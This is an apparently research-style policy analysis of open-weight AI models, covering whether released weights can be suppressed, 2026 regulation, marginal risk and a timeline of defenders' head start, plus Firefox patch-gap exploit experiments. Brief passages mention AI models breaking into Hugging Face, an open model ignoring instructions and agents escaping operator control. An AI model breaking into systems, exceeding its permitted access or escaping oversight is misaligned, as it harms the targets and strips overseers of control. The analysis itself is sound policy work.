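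We can't use these cases to estimate how often suppression succeeds, because nobody knows how many attempts there have been. But they do show that once many people have a file and want to keep it, it can survive prosecutors, court orders and large companies. The weights of a popular open model, with millions of downloads, are much more like the Liberator gun files than like an obscure file on three websites. Cases where a file was quietly suppressed are a better guide to leaks caught early. If the person who leaked LLaMA had sent it to two friends instead of posting it on 4chan, Meta might have contained it, and the public might never have known.

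Missing evidence can also make suppression look more effective than it was, because a file that has vanished from search engines may still be on thousands of private drives. LAION withdrew its dataset after the Stanford report and later released a cleaned version (404 Media, *Massive AI dataset back online after being cleaned of child sexual abuse*, 2024). People who had already downloaded the original still had their copies, and nobody can say how many of those remain.

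### How far weights resemble these files

Weights are enormously larger than most of the files in these cases. The AACS key was 16 bytes long, so people could print it on a T-shirt. Kimi K3 is 1,400 gigabytes, roughly 90 billion times as large, and would take about 31 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. People can't post a model that size in a comment section in protest, and relatively few websites will host it for free. If Hugging Face and a few similar sites removed a very large model, many casual users would probably never get it. Torrents make removal less effective, as the LLaMA leak showed, and so do the smaller, compressed versions that people make of popular models.

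Using the weights also takes hardware, just as using the Liberator files takes a printer and ammunition. A company that rents out servers can refuse to run a large model. Opponents of DeCSS and PGP had no such company to approach, because both programs ran on ordinary home computers. The hardware requirement is a weaker protection for small models, such as LLaMA's smallest version, and it was never much of an obstacle to a state or a well-funded criminal group.

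Models go out of date even when nobody campaigns against their use. Most people who wanted LLaMA in 2023 would now choose a better model, which may have stronger or weaker safeguards. This reduces the number of people who use an old model, but not what it can do. Whether that makes the world safer depends on the type of harm. An old model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as defenders use newer models to find and repair the same flaws first, but one that gives good advice about growing a pathogen remains as useful to a terrorist as it was at release.

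These cases are least reassuring about whether harm can be limited after a model's weights are released. AACS could block a stolen key because every new disc came with new encryption, and Microsoft could patch the particular Windows flaws that EternalBlue depended on. People who hold a model's weights can keep using them without anything from the developer, and no single fix would block everything the model can do, so defenders have to protect each possible target separately.

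## Legal and policy evidence on controls beyond the developer

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer choose the model's tools or permissions. Governments can still regulate the people who modify the model or run agents with it, and the companies that supply hosting and chips. They can also test a model before its developer publishes the weights. Most of the laws and bills of 2026 focus on the period before release, when one company still holds the model and can obey an order.

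### Rules that apply before release

The European Union's AI Act exempts a developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence from writing the technical documentation that other developers owe to regulators and to companies building on their models. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which regulators presume when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model against attack, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights.

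Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The developer of a hosted model could comply within hours. A developer that had published its weights could remove them from its own page, but the histories of DeCSS and LLaMA suggest that many copies would remain elsewhere.

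The United States has no comparable federal law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Officials use it to review certain closed models for cyber risk, and The Next Web reported that these reviews did not appear to cover open models. If so, the framework excludes the only releases that nobody can reverse. Outsiders cannot easily check, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

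The government has been much stricter with hosted models. In June it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1. The order worked because every user depended on Anthropic's service. If the government had issued the same order for GLM-5.3 in September, after Z.ai published the weights, no company could have carried it out.

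Three bills in Congress, none of them law as of December 4, would replace this improvised system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release.

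The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require developers to maintain a set level of human oversight and limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Both requirements would restrict granted power, but they would apply to developers. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. On any of the 2026 estimates of the capability lag, open models would match the best closed models of December 2026 well before those measures started.

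Lawmakers can write bills that treat publishing weights as a release. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Under the bill, releasing the weights of a model already available in another form can count as a substantial modification that requires a new risk assessment. Biometric Update describes a 2025 Senate bill that expressly covered open-source release and set a penalty of at least $1 million a day for developers that deployed a model without complying.

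Such a penalty would worry a company with American customers and assets more than a Chinese developer that gives its weights away. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, so a rule in China could do more to stop a dangerous release than a stricter one in the United States.

China's existing rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web. Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing "human control" over AI. On October 16 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. It covers deploying restricted models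 overseas but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API.

The draft might let Beijing refuse a new open release if officials treated publication as an export that needs a licence, but it would not help control weights that people already have. The ministry has not issued a final list, and until it does, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

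### People who modify models or attach tools

Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties for the modified part if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered open-weight models used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train them. It would have had to be 600 times as long to reach a third. Removing a model's refusals also takes far less computation than the threshold, so the people who published thousands of models without safeguards on Hugging Face probably have no developer's duties under this rule.

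The threshold suits its apparent purpose of not burdening every hospital that adapts a model to its own records. But computation is a poor measure of danger, because training on a few dozen examples can change which requests a model refuses. The guidelines also treat whoever uploads a model to a public repository as its provider, not the company that runs the repository.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, come closer to regulating the power granted to an AI system. They take effect later than the rules on models and have no exemption for open source. A company that uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it. This duty does not cover personal, non-professional use, such as a hobbyist giving OpenClaw his email password. An agent that pays a small firm's suppliers would probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

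The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, addresses affordances directly. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to consider a model's access to tools, the level of human oversight, how they release the model, and how easily somebody could remove its guardrails. They should also test it with scaffolds and tools like those people are likely to attach, such as OpenClaw, rather than only as a bare chatbot. OpenClaw's maintainers, however, have made no such commitments. Meta, then the best-known Western publisher of open weights, refused to sign the Code in July 2025.

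The July FRONTIER text takes a similar approach. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This includes harm from a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. Harm that a model causes in combination with other software counts only if the model contributed materially. A developer would therefore have to consider scaffolds that others might build.

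The law would require companies to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor only if, over three years, they had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Someone who downloads a model and connects it to a bank account would be far below both figures. The law would also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it. As algorithms improve, developers will be able to train equally dangerous models with less computation, so more such models will fall outside the law.

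CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers of frontier models should write and publish safety frameworks. Z.ai had none for GLM-5.2, but in November 2026 it helped the Beijing organisation Concordia AI write one for open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that many standard safety measures assume a developer can restrict access, monitor misuse or reverse a release. Publishing weights passes these powers to people downstream, who may not use them. The framework recommends that developers of open models set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities before release, because they cannot rely on anything after release to contain the risk.

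Such advice carries some weight coming from a company that publishes leading models, but it is not binding. The framework also leaves out loss-of-control risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse. The field evidence is thin, but it still seems reasonable to include these risks, because a closed developer can cut off an agent that escapes its operator's control if the agent depends on the developer's API, and the developer of an open model cannot.

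### Marginal risk

Whether a government should stop a release depends partly on what people can already get. The marginal risk of a model is the additional risk it creates compared with existing alternatives. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a procedure for estimating it. An analyst specifies a threat, estimates how serious it is without open models and how good the existing defences are, and then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse. For instance, a model that gives a would-be poisoner the same instructions as a library book adds little marginal risk.

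In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used this test in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report that President Biden had ordered. The NTIA compared the risks and benefits of open weights with those of closed models and other technologies, and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence, and to be ready to act if the risks grew. The conclusion was reasonable when the best open-weight model was Llama 3.1 405B, but it offers little guidance now that GLM-5.3 can build working exploits by itself.

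A weakness of the test is that small additions to risk accumulate. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this when they used the test to help justify releasing gpt-oss, and Bengio and colleagues also warn of it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Suppose that 10 attempts at some crime succeed each year, and that each new open model increases the number by 10%. Every developer can truthfully say that its model made little difference, but 26 attempts succeed each year after 10 releases, and 98 after 24.

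One remedy is to fix the baseline, as the July FRONTIER text does for information. A developer can disregard the risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the general type of AI model that the bill covers. It could cite a library book, for example, but not Kimi K3. The drawback is that a fixed baseline may block a model whose abilities are already widely available, which would protect nobody.

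The result also depends on which alternatives the analyst counts. GLM-5.3 was a large advance on earlier open models but only a small one on closed models already on sale. Those closed models, however, had filters and a provider that could close a customer's account. A fair comparison has to include those controls, and GLM-5.3 then looks like a large addition for an attacker and a smaller one for a security firm that already had approved access to them.

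### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

The debate became a public dispute in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that after Kimi K3 appeared, the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. On July 24, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from 25 companies and organisations, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta and CrowdStrike, which later investigated Vapor Panda's use of ARTEX. Although Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, they joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories.

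Much of the case for open weights is economic. Universities and small companies can build on an open model without training one from scratch, and can use a cheap specialised model where they don't need a frontier one. Customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. Competition between many developers and hosts lowers prices and shares the economic gains more widely.

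On safety, the letter's signatories accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that people can modify them in ways that are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models also fail, through breaches or misuse that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. If attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to find and repair weaknesses. A good example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 the same month, after its break-in.

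Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought that barring American companies from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition and do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This is a strong objection to any rule that only law-abiding users will follow.

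Amodei also proposed that governments keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He saw no reason to assume it does and, like Hendrycks and colleagues, gave biology as the worrying case. The evidence so far supports the letter on software and Amodei's concern about biology.

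Masnick's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, continues "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." Anthropic sells closed models and has never released an open one, so it would profit if rivals found distillation harder. Mandatory tests could also have the effect of a ban if regulators concluded that no open model with strong hacking skills could pass. That would hurt people who need such models for legitimate work, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya says includes sensitive data analysis and authorised security testing. The firm recommends that governments regulate capability, risk and enforceable controls instead of openness alone.

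Anthropic has also faced the opposite complaint. A draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). These thresholds are nearly the same as those in the July FRONTIER text. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and wrote that the draft would arguably make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they already were.

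Few people outside the companies are campaigning for a ban. Scott Alexander, who expects governments to impose one after the first serious attack, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral. He advised them to state their predictions honestly and save their political capital, because fighting such a strong coalition in advance would use up that capital and still fail. Waiting for a first disaster is riskier with biology than with hacking.

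### Hosts, chips and liability

The largest open models need powerful servers, which most people have to rent, so hosting companies gain some of the power that the developer has lost. How much power they gain depends on what they sell. A company that runs Kimi K3 and charges per token has much the same controls over its customers as Anthropic has with Claude. A company that rents out a bare server normally sees how much computing a customer uses and where the traffic goes, but not what the customer asks the model to do. It can still switch off the server if somebody reports an attack.

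The campaign against Cobalt Strike relied on hosts responding to such reports. Governments could build on it by requiring hosts to identify customers who rent enough hardware to run a frontier model, and to respond to reports within a day. The three bills in Congress, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, concentrate on developers. Unless lawmakers add duties for hosts, enforcement after a model's release will depend largely on hosts' terms of service and on police requests for help.

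Scott, who criticised the open-weights letter in an article for Truthout, pointed out that a few companies still control the infrastructure even when the weights are free. Nvidia leads the market for AI chips, Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing, and all four signed the letter. Scott considers this concentration unjust, but it is convenient for regulators, because rules for three cloud companies would cover a large share of the powerful servers that people can rent. Those rules would not cover a small host abroad that advertises that it asks customers no questions.

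Chip suppliers mainly influence the future, since even perfect export controls would not disable the chips that people already own. Amodei argued that export controls slow model training by developers beyond the reach of American law. The controls can also limit how many copies of a large model people run. But they did not prevent Kimi K3, and smuggling weakens them. In the first week of December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion.

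Courts could hold people liable for harm their agents cause. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and that Trahan has proposed a separate CLAIM Act to make it easier for such victims to sue developers. Developers would then have a reason to worry about harm that regulators had not foreseen. With published weights, however, a court would have to divide blame among the developer, whoever removed the safeguards, and the operator who gave the model a password. A developer that expected to pay for all of the harm might stop publishing weights, which supporters of openness would regard as in effect a ban.

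*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive and the renewed calls to replace it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly fills these gaps for products sold after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes liable as its manufacturer. This could apply to a company that sells a modified open model. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, so a volunteer who shares the same modified model for free would probably not be liable.

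Liability works best on companies that have money and can be found. Somebody with $50,000 who causes $1 billion in damage can lose only the $50,000. Insurance and lawsuits could still make ordinary businesses put sensible limits on their agents, which would prevent many accidents.

Rules on developers, hosts and businesses would reach most use of open models but few of the least cautious users. No government can inspect private machines worldwide. A person who runs GLM-5.3 on their own hardware doesn't need a hosting company, and the police might learn of the agent only from what it did to someone else.

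## Strategies that withhold power, tested on a worked timeline

Laws that bind developers, hosts and businesses have little effect on the least cautious users, so any plan to withhold power from AI has to account for people who will give a model as much power as they can. Three such plans have serious support: restraint by the developer, limits at the point of deployment, and a head start for defenders. They rest on different assumptions about who grants the power, and open weights weaken each in a different way.

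### Restraint, deployment limits and a head start

Under developer restraint, a company gives its newest model few tools and narrow permissions, then grants more as it observes the model and comes to trust it. It might let the model edit files on a sealed test machine for some weeks before letting it touch the company's own software. Because testing may have missed a harmful tendency, these limits reduce the damage the model can do while people look for one. The plan assumes that the developer decides what the model can do, which is true inside the company and mostly true of its own products, but customers who run the agent loop make many of these decisions. Some developers therefore also limit who can be a customer. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

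Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, not development. A new capability has little effect until someone turns it into a product and organisations change how they work. They expect this to stay slow where mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is Epic's sepsis prediction tool, which seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. On this view, institutions such as hospitals, banks and regulators decide whether to give an AI system power.

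In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their answer to misuse is resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

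Kapoor and Narayanan reject restricting who may have advanced AI. Enforcing such a policy would require governments to control open weights and even API access, and to have ongoing authority over what companies may release. They think these measures would gain a few months at most. They object less to testing models before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

A head start is meant to give defenders that time. AISI calls the capability lag "preparation time", in which defenders with the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

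Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the same window an "adaptation buffer". *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* includes many measures that don't need AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic and teaching infrastructure operators about coming threats. Toner favours delaying the spread of a dangerous capability for a while, but thinks trying to prevent it indefinitely would be invasive and ineffective. A head start depends on the developer being able to choose who gets the model first, and on nobody else being able to supply an equivalent until the defenders have finished.

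### A timeline for one capability

Suppose a closed developer releases a model with some dangerous capability at month 0, having had it internally for a while. An open-weight model matches it at month L. By month H, people can run a model that good on cheap hardware, such as a gaming computer. A protective measure takes T months. If work on it starts at month s, the period in which outsiders have the capability and the protection is unfinished lasts

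max(0, s + T − L) months.

Lags of 4 and 8 months cover most of the estimates from 2026, though Raschka most recently put the general lag at about three months. H is 12 months here because Epoch AI found that models on consumer hardware match the leading models within a year, although the ability to do long unattended tasks may take longer to reach a gaming computer. A software company might need three months to find and fix flaws in its product, a large firm might need six to patch all its machines, and a group of hospitals might need twelve to replace equipment that nobody can update. These values of T are illustrative, and many hospitals would take longer.

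If the work starts on the day of the closed release and proceeds at a steady pace, the results are:

| Lag (L) | Measure takes (T) | Work done by month L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 100% | 1 month to spare |
| 4 months | 6 months | 67% | 2 months exposed |
| 4 months | 12 months | 33% | 8 months exposed |
| 8 months | 3 months | 100% | 5 months to spare |
| 8 months | 6 months | 100% | 2 months to spare |
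| 8 months | 12 months | 67% | 4 months exposed |

A longer lag helps more than the last column shows. In a hypothetical 12-month programme that protects 1,000 hospitals at a steady rate, a lag of 4 months leaves 667 hospitals unprotected when the open model arrives. That number falls to zero over the next 8 months, for a total of about 2,667 hospital-months of exposure. With a lag of 8 months, 333 hospitals are unprotected and the programme needs 4 more months, which gives about 667 hospital-months. Doubling the lag cuts total exposure by three quarters, so a delay can be worthwhile even when it is much too short for the programme to finish.

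The benefit disappears if people treat the delay as a reason to wait. Narayanan argued in slides for a World Bank talk that nonproliferation makes shocks "much more sudden when they do occur". The timeline supports this only if restricting access causes people to prepare later. For example, if a lag of 8 months persuaded a firm to wait until month 5 to start a measure that takes six months, it would finish at month 11 and be exposed for three months. A firm with a lag of 4 months that started at once would be exposed for two.

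Starting before the release has the same effect as lengthening the lag. If defenders begin two months early, they finish a six-month measure just as a four-month lag ends, though a twelve-month measure still leaves them exposed for six months. Toner would have them start even sooner, as soon as people can clearly forecast a capability. The developer knows the most at that stage, so starting then depends partly on whether it is willing to warn others about a model it hasn't announced.

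The history of Mythos Preview fits the model fairly well. Anthropic's staff had a version in late February 2026, the company announced it in early April, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28. If GLM-5.3 counts as a match, which is slightly generous, L was just under five months. A defender who got access in April and needed three months was ready in time. A defender who needed six months finished in October, more than a month late. One who needs twelve will finish in April 2027.

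Those dates apply to defenders whom Anthropic chose. Baptista and Chen reported in Reuters Z.ai's argument that advanced defensive tools should also be available to smaller security teams and open-source developers. Z.ai has an obvious interest in saying so, but the timeline supports it. A small team that needs such a model for its defensive work, and can't get one until the weights are public, starts at month L. It is then exposed for the full T months, whether the lag was 4 months or 8, although it can still benefit from repairs that defenders with earlier access have made to software it uses.

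### What survives after open weights catch up

Developer restraint loses much of its protective value at month L, at least for the capability in question. Suppose the developer wants six months of good behaviour before it gives the model wide permissions. With a four-month lag, outsiders will have had two months to give an equally capable open model any permissions they like. If the developer waits twelve months, they will have had eight. The developer's customers may also switch to the open model well before the trial ends.

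The restraint still protects the developer from its own model. A leading laboratory can run far more copies than a hobbyist, and its systems hold the weights of its next model, so a hidden flaw could be especially harmful there. By month L the developer will probably have a stronger model, to which it can apply the same caution. At any given time, restraint therefore covers whatever the developer can do that outsiders can't yet match, which is a lead of a few months. However, the developer's findings about its own model may not apply to the open one, because a different company trained it on different data.

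Limits at deployment hold up better because they don't depend on who holds the weights. A bank that requires a second approval for large transfers will do so whether the request comes from Claude or GLM-5.3. A hospital that uses an open model faces the same medical regulators as one that uses a closed model. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about biology, where an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. A DNA supplier that screens its orders can stop someone whose model has no safeguards.

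But somebody has to build the defences first, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They blame a system with too many points at which someone can block action. Resilience also needs more people to cooperate than a restriction on a few companies does. They argue against restricting access because it gains only months. But if hospitals need twelve months and the lag is four, those months are valuable, and the strongest version of their strategy would combine resilience with restrictions.

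Kapoor and Narayanan are also reassured by the history of older software for finding security flaws, which has been "superhuman" at this for years and freely available to everyone. Defenders adopted it and software became safer. The comparison is less reassuring now that an open model can turn a flaw into a complete attack, since a person with an older tool generally had to do much of that work. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default. They recall that when computer worms were new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites before defences improved.

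Between months L and H, hosting companies can still limit some uses because people without a powerful server have to rent one. If H is 12, this period lasts eight months when L is 4 and four months when L is 8. If a new rule requiring hosts to identify their customers took twelve months to arrive, it would take effect just as the capability reached gaming computers. The number of people who could hold the capability would then rise sharply, and hosts could not control most of them.

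If defenders repair bugs during a head start, users who install the repairs stay protected after month L, when attackers get a comparable model. Firefox is the best example. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, so its monthly rate rose roughly 14-fold.

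Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement both to more capable models and to the engineers' better techniques for steering them and filtering out false reports. An organisation with few engineers might find hundreds of flaws and have nobody to check or repair them. Defenders found 10,000 vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing, but a flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair.

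Some equipment may never get the repair. A commentator in SecureWorld's *Alert* pointed to security cameras, door-access panels and heating controls, whose owners often don't know what they have and seldom update it. If nobody ever installs the repair, T is infinite and no lag is long enough.

### Browser fixes that arrive too late

Even Mozilla, which updates its software far more often than a hospital does, can deliver fixes too slowly. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix in the published code before users receive it. The delay between publishing a fix and delivering it is called the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry and colleagues, 2026) describes Epoch AI's October 2026 experiment with Firefox, which shows how an open model can exploit this gap.

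For each version of Firefox, the team gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public at its release and up to 48 hours to build an attack. The model succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, taking 12 hours at its fastest. Visiting the resulting web page would have let the attacker read files on the user's computer, including saved passwords. None of the companies hosting the model blocked the work, which the team had described as a security exercise.

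The $1,000 cost per attack excludes most of what the team spent on Firefox, which was over $100,000 including the work of building a realistic test environment. A beginner might not have been able to repeat an attack for $1,000. GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome, on which the team spent a similar total, though the team thought a stronger open model might succeed. The attacks on the newest versions of Firefox depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so later attacks of this kind should be harder.

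Firefox and Chrome now ship weekly updates. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random moment in the seven-day cycle and goes out with the next update. An attacker who needs two days to exploit the bug will finish before the update ships 5/7 (about 71%) of the time. One who needs 12 hours will do so about 93% of the time. These figures are too pessimistic in assuming that every attempt works, but too optimistic in assuming that every user installs the update immediately. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a bug private for several months after fixing it because some people update slowly.

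The timeline is in months, but this kind of attack happens in the patch gap, the days between a fix's publication and its installation by users. A new gap opens with every fix. A company that fixed all its known flaws by month 3 would look safe in the table, but it will find new flaws after month L, and each published fix will give attackers a clue before users have the update. Before open models could do this work, exploiting the patch gap took expertise and time, or access to a restricted model. Publishing more fixes gives attackers more clues, although each fix also removes a flaw for good once users install it.

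Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then ship them faster. Both steps would give attackers less time without requiring a recall of GLM-5.3. Fixes are harder to keep private when a project's code is public, and models are getting better at identifying fixes from finished programs. Ament and colleagues take no position on whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

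### Whether only the most capable model matters

A common reply is that old capabilities matter little, because whoever has the strongest model can defend against everyone else's. Toner, who has often heard this argument, gives the example of a newer model's medical knowledge being used to develop vaccines against viruses that an older model helped design. If this is right, a developer that keeps its best model under control has dealt with most of the danger, whatever people do with open weights.

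It is partly right. Toner separates goals that concern the frontier, such as knowing how close anyone is to AGI, from goals that concern a fixed level of capability, such as stopping a novice from hacking a power grid. A stronger model elsewhere doesn't make the novice's model worse at hacking. As a commenter on Toner's post put it, "automation isn't automatic". The stronger model makes the grid safer only if somebody has used it to repair the grid, and that repair is itself a measure that takes T months.

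Restricting what a model may do can also slow repairs. A strong model that may only report flaws to a human can't install fixes in a thousand hospitals overnight, while someone with a weaker model can let it keep attacking during that time.

In AISI's simulated company network, the best closed model completed the attack in seven of ten attempts and Kimi K3 in one of ten. If those rates held, an attacker who ran Kimi K3 unchecked 100 times would break in about ten times. An attacker whose provider shut down their account after ten attempts with the best closed model would break in about seven times. The weaker model would do more harm once it got more than about seven times as many attempts. However, Kimi K3's success rate is very uncertain, and a real company's staff might notice the attacks early or only after many attempts.

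More attempts help only if the weaker model can do the job at all. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, and running it longer would probably not have changed that. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found a difference of degree when it tested models on recent security patches. Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches, and Anthropic's weaker public models, with their safeguards off, also built some, but fewer.

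Open and closed models may be nearly interchangeable for ordinary work. Mozilla concludes from its task-length figures that either kind can do jobs that take a person less than eight hours. This is too confident, because the figures give the task length at which a model fails half the time. But a criminal who can retry for a few dollars doesn't need the model to succeed every time.

Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* applies this to organised crime. He argues that no single difficult task holds most criminal groups back, so a model that is moderately good at many tasks could help them more than a brilliant one they can't use. With a private model, a few people could manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in. The ARTEX campaigns fit this well, except that the attackers may not have been running private copies.

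So a weaker model with full autonomy matters more than a stronger one under restraint when it is already good enough for the harmful task, its user can give it the access and attempts it needs, and the targets are still unprotected. All three conditions hold today for poorly defended businesses, and for a few days at a time for a well-maintained browser. The weaker model doesn't have to be reliable. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular, which might put off a careful business but adds to the danger when somebody runs the model without checks.

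The stronger model matters more when the harm requires an ability that nothing else has, or when the restraint might fail, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Defenders would have better models than an older open model that escaped its owner, but they might not have better models than the newest closed one. Toner excludes this risk from her argument for adaptation buffers, because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves.
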